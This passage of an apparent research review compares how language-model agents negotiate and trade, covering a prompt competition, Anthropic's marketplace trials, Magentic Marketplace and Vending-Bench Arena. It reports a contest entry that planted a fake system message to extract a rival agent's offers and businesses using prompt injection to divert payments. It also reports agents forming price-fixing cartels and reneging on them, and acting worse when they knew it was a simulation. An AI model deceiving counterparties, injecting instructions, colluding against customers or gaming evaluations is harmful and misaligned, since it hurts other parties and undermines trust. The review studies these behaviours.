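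The choice of prompt had a large effect on average scores but explained little of the variation between individual negotiations. In the rental case, the average score ranged from 1,378 points for the worst prompt to 2,460 for the best. But individual results varied so much that the choice among the 197 prompts accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in rental scores, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations. The figures for the chair and the job are about 2 and 1 per cent. The choice of prompt therefore matters much more to a firm that negotiates thousands of contracts than to someone renting one flat, who might not notice the difference.

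### Tactics that work on language models

Some of the most successful tactics had little to do with manner. "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, hiding an instruction in text that another model would read. It sent what looked like a system message, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message falsely promised that the sender would not see the answer. When the other agent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to do that, a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The entry was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left.

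The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before every negotiation. Its prompt told the model to reason step by step about its role, its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Negotiation teachers give people the same advice, but few people would follow it fully in each of almost 400 negotiations per exercise. Current models often reason at length without being told to, so this prompt would probably help less today.

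### One model, different users

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied the people who write the prompts. Each participant wrote prompts for a buying agent and a selling agent to negotiate the sale of a used Toyota Camry, and could test the prompts as often as they liked. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants received a bonus that depended on how much of the surplus their agents obtained. Everyone had the same goal and the agents used the same model, so neither preferences nor software could explain differences in results.

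The results still varied widely, with clusters at no deal and an even split. The writers' personal characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. Embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, explained 63 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1 to 3 per cent from the MIT competition, because such percentages depend heavily on how much random variation the researchers averaged out.

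In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas and colleagues also had people negotiate over the car directly. Results varied at least as much when agents did the bargaining, so giving everyone the same model didn't make outcomes more equal. Some links between personal characteristics and results reversed, which suggests that a good negotiator isn't necessarily good at instructing an agent, a skill Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency". Some of this apparent skill may be effort, since an even split in both roles earned a bonus of only $2.

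### Why instructions mattered little in marketplace trials

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for asking prices, but the choice between two Claude models did affect prices. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas and colleagues, found instead that prompts mattered a lot and better models made little difference. Project Swap, the later book-trading trial, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

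One possible reason is that the marketplace instructions were weaker. They came from an interview of less than ten minutes, in which some people asked for hard bargaining. The MIT entrants wrote and revised whole strategies, and their agents were told to rely on nothing else. None of these studies tested this explanation. For the nearest evidence, Keluskar and colleagues compared harsh and mild adjectives to find out how much of the persona's effect came from hostile wording. The harsh adjectives reduced agreement on deals more than the mild ones did, but this doesn't show that stronger wording would have changed marketplace prices.

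Aggressive sellers in Project Deal received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. Anthropic's adjustment for asking price makes sense if these sellers had better things to sell. However, an asking price is also an instruction to the agent, and a tough user may get more money by setting a high one. Numbers in a prompt may matter more than its tone, which would fit the large effect of prompted patience in Liang and Xu's contract game. None of these experiments varied the numbers and the tone separately.

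The agents in Project Deal also had less to bargain over. The median price was $12, while the agents in the car experiment had $4,000 to divide. But small stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger Claude model still got better prices in the same market. A proper test would give agents the same instructions and vary the gap between the two sides' limits, which these studies didn't do.

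Project Deal had 69 participants, only some of whom gave aggressive instructions. Buyers who did paid an estimated $0.56 more, and the reported *p*-value implies a 95 per cent interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Buyers represented by the stronger model paid $2.45 less, which falls within that interval, so the trial can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers as much as a better model did. The MIT team found that it needed about 200 negotiations per agent to rank its agents reliably.

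Finally, Project Deal compared Anthropic's flagship of the time with its smallest model, while every agent in the MIT competition used the same model. A wide gap between models makes instructions look less important, even if their effect in dollars is the same. Jeon and colleagues varied both the model and the instructions within one experiment and found effects of similar size, but their models also differed greatly in ability. This explanation doesn't account for the car experiment, where Imas and colleagues did try better models.

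*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes experiments that would separate more of these causes. Researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance themselves, instead of scoring other people's prompts, and would vary the opponent's manner, each side's power and the underlying model. They would also have to check how the agents behave, since raising a warmth setting from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80.

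## Agents trading in marketplaces

In Anthropic's Project Deal and Project Swap, unlike in nearly all the experiments so far, the agents acted for real people, who afterwards handed over the items their agents had traded. Two simulations resemble commercial use in other ways. In Magentic Marketplace, the agents have to find a seller before they can bargain, and in Vending-Bench Arena, they run competing businesses for a simulated year.

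### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each interview became the prompt for that person's agent. The agents then traded in the company's messaging system, where a program gave them turns at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees could not step in, even to approve a purchase.

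Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's flagship at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants didn't learn which run it was until they had answered a survey. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

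In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in 5.4 deals in the real run. The three runs that weren't real, two of which included Haiku, averaged 199 deals, slightly more than the real one, so the difference isn't evidence that weaker models shrank the market. Opus users may have made deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

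Anthropic compared the prices of the same item in different runs. In the mixed runs, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. A second analysis used all 782 deals from the four runs and separated the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12.

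A few expensive items may account for much of the gain. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35. The same two people traded a broken folding bike for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. If both items are among the 44, they account for more than a third of the total difference. Comparing the prices in percentages would show whether an ordinary $12 item also sold for much more.

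Anthropic also cautions that the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price figures overstate how well it bargained with any given buyer. Differences in what the agents traded distort the simple averages too. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap of $5.55 is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item.

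### Whether people noticed

In the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on another seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

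Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this well, but the rankings are weaker evidence. A split of 17 to 11 could occur if people had no preference, but it is also just compatible with three quarters of people preferring the Opus bundle.

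A principal may not notice that their agent is bargaining badly, so they can't rely on feeling cheated as a sign of it. Second-hand goods have no list price, so a seller who gets $10 for a lamp has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $13. The bundles also contained different things, and a person may reasonably be happier paying slightly too much for something they wanted than getting a bargain on something they didn't.

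### What the null result on instructions can show

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect, which means only that the data are compatible with no effect. How much we can conclude from this depends on which other effects the data are also compatible with.

The table compares the estimates for the model with those for the instructions. The ranges are rough 95 per cent intervals calculated from Anthropic's *p*-values.

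| Outcome | Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | Effect of aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (0 to +14) | +5.2 points (−8 to +18) |
| Price the seller gets | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to +$2.70) |
| Price the buyer pays | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) |

The second row, which is the most informative, suggests that aggressive instructions gained sellers at most about $2.70 per item after adjustment for their higher asking prices. The trial therefore rules out a large effect for sellers.

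The trial rules out much less in the other two rows. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale is nearly as big as the effect of the model, and it looks like no effect only because the range around the estimate is wide. For buyers, even if aggressive instructions had saved as much as Opus did, the trial would have found a significant effect only about one time in four.

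Anthropic's conclusion that "model quality mattered much more" than instructions is only a reasonable guess from this trial. The effect of the model was statistically significant and the effect of instructions was not, but showing that the two effects differ requires testing the difference directly. By a rough calculation from the same figures, that difference could be due to chance for both sellers and buyers.

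The trial measured the effect of the model better than the effect of the instructions, because Anthropic assigned models at random and many people had both models. People chose their own bargaining instructions and kept them in all four runs, so repeating the market averaged out some of the luck in trading but didn't add more people who had asked for hard bargaining to compare with the others.

The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent haggled for a folding bike as a cowboy who wiped away a tear while offering $55 against an asking price of about $75. The two agents then settled at $65, about halfway between the two prices. A model can therefore change its style completely and still split the difference.

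### Capability more than style

Project Deal is the best evidence in this literature that the choice of model can cost real people money. It is much weaker evidence about negotiating styles, because it compares the top and bottom models in one company's range. Opus may have earned more because it was more competent at keeping track of a busy channel, judging what things were worth, or avoiding mistakes.

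The ruby sale may also reflect a difference in negotiating style. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. But one sale can't show whether Haiku tends to ask for low prices or just misjudged the ruby's value.

Opus 4.5 beat Haiku but ranked eleventh of 13 models in PieArena's price case, so beating Haiku does not make it a strong negotiator in general. An employee with Opus had an advantage over a colleague with Haiku, but might have been at a disadvantage against someone whose agent ran on GPT-5. A trial designed to measure style would put models of similar ability from different providers into the same market.

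### Project Swap

One participant in Project Deal found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste accurately. Harder bargaining would have lowered the price but would not have prevented the duplicate purchase.

Anthropic studied this kind of failure in Project Swap, published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled with each other on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check each agent's estimate of their preferences.

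Ten books make 45 pairs. The agents put about 27 of these pairs (61 per cent) in the same order as their people did, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but an agent with this much information and a free choice between two typical books would still pick the one its person liked less about four times in ten. Better haggling can't correct this, because the agent would be bargaining for the wrong book.

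Anthropic found that the agents traded well on the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because that information was incomplete. In bargaining terms, most of the loss was in value creation. When a book goes to someone who won't enjoy it, that person loses and no one else gains, whereas a low price for a ruby at least benefits the buyer.

The finding that the model mattered more than the instructions is better evidence than Project Deal's null result. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, which averages out much more of the luck in trading than four runs can. They also chose the instructions themselves, so the comparison doesn't depend on what sort of person asks for an aggressive agent. But the finding applies only to the instructions they tried, and to negotiating outcomes, which were the smaller part of the problem.

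### Magentic Marketplace

The agents in Project Swap knew too little about their own principals. Agents can also know too little about sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from a Microsoft team, studied this problem in a simulated market. Assistant agents shopped on behalf of up to 100 customers among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other.

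Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. The assistant had to search, write to businesses, wait for their proposals and pay for one. The customer's gain was

*gain* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the usual price of the items. If the food normally costs $20, then buying it for $22 from a restaurant with parking gains the customer $18. Buying it for $15 from a restaurant without parking loses $15. A low price is therefore no use unless the assistant has asked the right questions first.

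The researchers ran each condition five times and compared markets run with different models. When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With a more realistic keyword search, all the proprietary models did worse, though they still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items and ignoring the extras. So, as in Project Swap, the agents were better at making deals than at the matching beforehand.

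When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently wrote to every business on the list, but this didn't get customers better deals. Most of the other models wrote to only a few businesses, however long the list was.

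One reason may be that the assistants rarely compared proposals. They accepted the first one 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. An assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is therefore more likely to get an unsuitable proposal first and accept it.

GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor proposal it received 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. That is a ratio of 4.5, so the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues report for answering first overstates the effect for this model. The percentages seem to rest on about 15 purchases per model in each version, too few to rank the models reliably, but models from several providers favoured the first proposal. In a market like this, a business might gain more from an agent that replies quickly than from one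 that bargains well.

The models differed more in how easily a business could manipulate them. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards or rumours of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, as one entrant did in the MIT competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that had planted the injection. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted but was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant version. GPT-4.1 was also fairly robust, even though it comes from OpenAI, as GPT-4o does, so the difference between models looks more like one of competence than of provider or style.

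### Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in these markets each served one person or business and faced the same competitors only briefly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run vending machines for a simulated year. In the solo version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is its final bank balance. The published scores average five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

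TechFeed reports that in an Arena round from 24 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Human pseudonyms concealed each model's identity from its rivals, but not the fact that it was an AI system.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the pricing. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

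Some invented sales figures illustrate the incentive. Suppose the three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 and makes $19.50. If one machine cuts its price by a cent and attracts every customer, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, until the others respond. If all three end up charging $1.60, each makes $3. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, but unlike in the earlier ones, their cooperation comes at the customers' expense. Most countries would treat the same agreement between real competitors as illegal price-fixing.

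A cooperative style may therefore be a liability in some jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma games, and Futurism reports that it formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier Arena contest. The same tendency could explain both results, though one contest is weak evidence for that. Honesty doesn't prevent price-fixing, since a model can join a cartel and keep every promise it makes to the other members. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models.

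Models from different providers don't differ in whether they fix prices. All three models in the July round accepted the price floor. In a simulated auction described in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used its messages to negotiate and enforce price floors, although the prompt didn't suggest this. Some of the agents also took turns making the profitable trades.

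Sol's undercutting is more likely to reflect a difference in style. It resembles that of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model that often undercut in the first round of the traveller's dilemma. But undercutting is also the standard strategy in both situations, and the July balances come from a single round. Sol finished only about $400 ahead of Opus 5, and a second round might well reverse their order.

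Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) makes the result look firmer than it is by including Opus 5's highest average balance, $11,182, in its account of the contest. According to TechFeed, that figure is the model's average over five solo runs, and Sol won the Arena round. The solo scores are more reliable than the Arena result, but they don't show whether a model cooperates with rivals or betrays them, because each model runs its machine alone.

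The models may also have treated the contest as a game. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they knew they were in a simulation, and that they behaved worse in the Arena than when running a machine alone. People who deceive others in a game, such as by bluffing at poker, don't necessarily do so in business. Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that the same applies to models, because it is less clear that they reliably distinguish a simulation from the real thing.

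## Whether the styles are stable and where they come from

A model that double-crosses its rivals in a vending contest might still bargain fairly over a lease, so a principal needs to know whether a style seen in one experiment would appear again in their own negotiations.

### What would count as a stable style

Styles can fairly be called stable if models, ranked by their share of the surplus, stay in the same order when the task, role, language, prompt wording or model version changes. Requiring a model to get the same share everywhere would be too strict, since any seller does worse against a stubborn buyer.

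The ranking of models changes less when the goods change than when the kind of negotiation changes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced abstract prices with real products, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. In Zhu and colleagues' cases, the correlation between negotiating job offers and haggling over a single price was about −0.1.

In Liang and Xu's contract game, the three flagship models' ranking as sellers was the exact reverse of their ranking as buyers. On average, whether it was selling or buying, GPT-5.2 settled on terms that were better for the seller than those the other two models reached in the same role. Qwen3-Max settled on terms that were better for the buyer. This tendency is stable across roles, which fits a difference in style better than a difference in skill.

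### The four families compared

In this table, a dash means that the study tested no model from the family or didn't describe its play.

| Study and task | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, price against a script | Gemini 3.1 Pro opens strongly and concedes little | GPT-5.4 drifts towards the opponent's price | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 open strongly and concede little | Qwen3.6-Plus opens moderately, then concedes |
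| Liang and Xu, supply contract | Gemini-3-Pro does well in both roles | GPT-5.2 sells well and buys badly | – | Qwen3-Max buys well and sells very badly |
| Zhu and colleagues, job offers and single price | Gemini-3-Pro ranks 2nd on jobs, 7th on price | GPT-5.2 ranks 11th on jobs, 3rd on price | Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 1st on jobs, 11th on price | – |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end | Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely forgives | GPT-4o-mini forgives about half the time | Claude 3 Haiku forgives most | – |
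| Affonso, ten-round prisoner's dilemma | Gemini 3 Pro returns cooperation until the last round | GPT-5 Nano almost always defects | Claude Opus 4.6 returns cooperation, often to the end | – |
| Willis and colleagues, written strategies | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changes least with the instruction | GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish program gives up for good after two bad rounds | Claude Haiku 4.5's collective program sometimes contributes alone | – |
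| Huynh and colleagues, collective-risk game | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite pays an equal share | GPT-5.6 Luna cuts its payments most when partners are generous | Claude Haiku 4.5 pays slightly more than its share | Qwen3-235B skips the last payment |

The studies agree most about how Google's larger models bargain. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did well in the first two experiments in the table, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ríos and colleagues' price game. The main exception is Gemini-3-Pro's seventh place in the single-price case. Google's models also tend to defect when a repeated game is about to end, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept contributing in the last round of the collective-risk game.

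Anthropic's models seem fairly cooperative unless prompted to be selfish. Evidence on how well they haggle is mixed, as Opus 4.5 did badly on price and Opus 4.6 did well, but they faced different kinds of opponent. Opus 4.6 had both the best bargaining score in TERMS-Bench and the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's games, so a cooperative model can still bargain well.

OpenAI's models resemble each other least, though they also differ most in size and age. In self-play, the Qwen3 models reached deals that favoured the buyer in both the supply contract and the car sale, but Qwen3.6-Plus did better as a seller against a scripted opponent.

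Most of these conflicts involve different versions, so they can't settle whether a style persists. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are a useful exception, because both took part in two of the bargaining studies. Gemini-3-Pro did better in the supply contract and the job offers, and GPT-5.2 did better in the licence and single-price cases. Even with the versions fixed, then, the order of these two models seems to depend on the task. (The ranks are noisy enough that some of this may be luck.)

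### What happens when a company releases a new version

In Affonso's games, Google's small models overtook OpenAI's in cooperation as part of a longer trend. OpenAI's cooperation rate had already dropped to 39 per cent with GPT-4.1 Mini, while Google's had started at 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A firm that chose GPT-4o Mini over Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was more cooperative would, after two upgrades, have had a less cooperative model than if it had chosen Google's.

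However, Affonso overstates the change by warning that GPT-5 Mini "defects 33 times more frequently" than GPT-4o Mini. The 33 comes from comparing the *cooperation* rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. GPT-5 Mini defects 94 per cent of the time, not quite twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, which defects 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so not every OpenAI model became uncooperative.

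Affonso also reports that a model's provider predicts cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Anthropic's models may account for much of this effect. Affonso converted about 41,500 of the models' written explanations into lists of numbers and measured how closely each company's models clustered. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that a model is closer to another company's models than to its own. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's scored between −0.54 and −0.68. Without Anthropic, models from the same company were no closer together than models from different companies.

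But the Anthropic models all came from the 4.5 and 4.6 releases, whereas OpenAI's ranged from GPT-4o Mini to the GPT-5 generation. A company's models are likely to look more consistent if a study covers only a narrow range of releases. Including an older model, such as the more forgiving Claude 3 Haiku, might have made Anthropic's models look less consistent too.

### Bargaining in other languages

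In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Claude Haiku models play the three NegotiationArena games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The rules stayed in English, and one added line specified the bargaining language. Every model played every other model in both roles, for 4,320 games in total.

The effect of language depended on the game. In the game where one player proposed how to divide 100 units, the other accepted 93 per cent of the time in English, 87 in Punjabi and 84 in Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. In the price game, language made no clear difference to who gained. In the trading game, the models exchanged more resources in the three Indian languages, which Sinha and colleagues call richer exploration. But the two players' combined total was 60 units in every language, so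 the extra trading created no value.

The ranking of the models varied less across languages than the amounts they obtained. In all four languages, GPT-4o gained most as a seller and GPT-3.5 gained most as a buyer. GPT-4o sellers obtained 19 to 20 of the 20 units of surplus in English, but 13 to 17 in Gujarati. GPT-3.5 sellers obtained almost nothing in English and sold at a small loss in Gujarati. Sinha and colleagues tried three other wordings of the language instruction in the division game, including one written in the language being tested, and the main differences between languages remained.

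*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) reports a much larger effect with a newer model. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled in English and Korean over 12 second-hand items and rentals, and some buyers had an assigned persona. This produced 430 usable negotiations.

| Buyer's persona | Deals in English (%) | Deals in Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6 | 98.6 |
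| None | 25.0 | 73.6 |
| Headstrong | 34.0 | 59.7 |
| All buyers | 52.5 | 77.3 |

A headstrong persona was associated with fewer deals in Korean and slightly more in English, although the English difference could be due to chance. Buyers opened at nearly the same prices in both languages, but Korean-language sellers later gave up an extra 35 per cent of the distance between the two sides' target prices.

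Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, but the deals aren't directly comparable because cooperative buyers, who were told to concede readily, made about 63 per cent of the English deals and 43 per cent of the Korean ones.

Part of the gap in agreement rates comes from a very low rate in English. When the buyer had no persona and the seller no urgent need for cash, only 11 per cent of English negotiations ended in a deal, mostly because the buyer treated its target price as a strict limit and left. Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions as well as the conversation, so the Korean wording of the target may have sounded less strict. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash and again found more deals in Korean, by 14 percentage points, but the interval reached zero. Both experiments used self-play, so they can't show whether the two models would keep the same order when negotiating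 against each other in Korean.

### Disputes between models and between people

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, also compared models with people, this time in an angry dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. Both have posted hostile reviews, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies. The researchers compared 248 role-played disputes between people with 250 from each of four models, with each model playing both sides. They gave the models Big Five personality traits in roughly the same proportions as the people had.

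People walked away from 13 per cent of the disputes. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53 per cent, GPT-4.1 in 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in none. An automatic classifier rated Claude's messages as the angriest, so an angry tone didn't mean a model was about to walk away.

Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly slow to leave hopeless negotiations in TERMS-Bench, but Claude Sonnet 4 usually failed to reach a deal in Keluskar and colleagues' product negotiations. Together, these results don't suggest that Claude models are generally determined to agree.

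In a companion study, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon and colleagues asked whether personality traits have the same effects in models as in people. They mostly don't. None of the people's traits predicted how well they did, while agreeable personas did worse in all three models tested. (The researchers had also made the apology matter more to agreeable agents, which may have affected their scores.)

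The models still differed from one another when given personas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet devoted 19 to 21 per cent of its statements to facts, whichever trait was high. The figure was about 3 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 2 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 21 to 23 per cent for people. This comparison may understate the personas' effect, because an agent that is high in several traits is counted in several groups. Still, the tenfold difference between Claude and Gemini is hard to attribute to anything but the models. People tended to begin with facts and move on to proposals, whereas the models changed their approach much less during a dispute.

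### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

Personality questionnaires are much cheaper to run than thousands of negotiations, but they seem to predict models' behaviour poorly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control, then tested them for risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion). Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, about what chance would produce. An agreeable persona raised a model's agreeableness score but had no clear effect on its sycophancy.

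One possible reason is that questionnaires designed for people cover the wrong things. Contreras tested this with 300 questions about habits that models actually have, such as refusing too often, and still found the average correlation of .09 mentioned earlier. Human raters and model judges agreed moderately well about the behaviour, so it was measurable. Self-reported wordiness was the best predictor, correlating at .40 with human ratings, but it barely predicted how many words a model wrote. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure across 25 models, even though its test scenarios were based on the questionnaire statements.

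Asking a model about a specific task helps predict its behaviour in some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task, such as how cautiously they would turn over cards in a gambling game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions do, with an average correlation of .40 over three of the four tasks. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation held for honesty and implicit bias but broke down for sycophancy. Personas made the answers more consistent between conversations but did not make the behaviour match them.

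That .40 correlation describes how a single model's answers and actions vary together when its settings change. Someone choosing between models needs answers that rank different models correctly, and Contreras's results suggest that questionnaire answers mostly don't. The correlation also varied widely between models. It was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said. Han, Kocielnik and Contreras didn't test bargaining, but there is little reason to expect questionnaires to work better there.

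### Possible causes

A company builds a model in stages, and any of them could shape its style. The model first learns from a huge body of text. In preference training, the company then rewards answers that raters prefer. Some companies also train the model to have a chosen character, as Anthropic does using written principles. Reasoning training rewards correct solutions to problems. Whoever runs the model can then give it a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

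Affonso argues that similar training data makes models alike in competence, while each company's later training makes them differ in cooperation. In his games, coordination rates ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data and keeping the later training fixed.

**Preference training.** Han and colleagues compared six open models with versions that had gone through later training, usually a mixture of example answers and preference training. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their answers varied less. The comparison is sound because each pair shares its earlier training data, but it measured only questionnaire answers. The nearest evidence on bargaining is Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment,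 in which training Qwen3-8B for profit made it less honest and got it better prices. The experiment shows that later training can create a bargaining style, but not that ordinary preference training produced the styles of commercial models.

**Character training.** Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models resemble each other because of the company's written principles, but he accepts that his data can't establish this. The narrow range of versions he tested could also explain the resemblance. No study in this report has compared the same model with and without character training.

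Extended thinking made little difference to cooperation in Affonso's study. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with it and 39.8 per cent without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time with it and 28.5 per cent without it. More reasoning effort made o3-mini contribute more in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, and it helped Gemini preserve the energy reserve. These experiments changed how long a trained model thinks, not whether it has had reasoning training.

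Researchers have tested system prompts more thoroughly than any other cause of these styles, because anyone can change a prompt without changing the model. The effects on prices, agreement and cooperation are often large. But a prompt can't by itself explain why models that receive the same one behave differently. Those differences must come from how the models respond to the prompt, which depends on their training or design.

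### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiment would start from one open model that has learned only from text. Researchers would give it just enough training to follow instructions, then make eight versions covering every combination of preference, character and reasoning training, including none. They would train each version three times with different random seeds, making 24 models, because a difference between two single models could be luck. Repeating the procedure with a second starting model, of the same design but trained on different text, would bring the total to 48.

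All 48 models would bargain as buyer and as seller against the same scripted opponent, then play a repeated game and a shared-resource game. The researchers would use two system prompts and two languages throughout. If the original training text matters most, models with the same starting point should resemble each other whatever training came later. If character training matters most, adding it should move both groups in the same direction, by more than the variation between seeds. The design would also detect combined effects, such as character training that affects bargaining only in models that have had reasoning training.

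Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed that a small model can be trained to bargain, but small models may not behave like flagship models. Before this training, Qwen3-8B did not show the pattern that their other five models shared. A company could run a simpler test on a flagship model by saving a copy after each stage of training and giving every copy the same negotiations. This would show when a style appears, but not whether the same stage would have produced it in a model trained differently up to that point.

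## Choosing and supervising a model for negotiation or allocation

A firm can use a negotiating model without knowing which stage of training produced its style, but it has to decide how much the choice of model is worth, how to test the candidates, and what the model may agree to without asking anyone.

### Where models already negotiate

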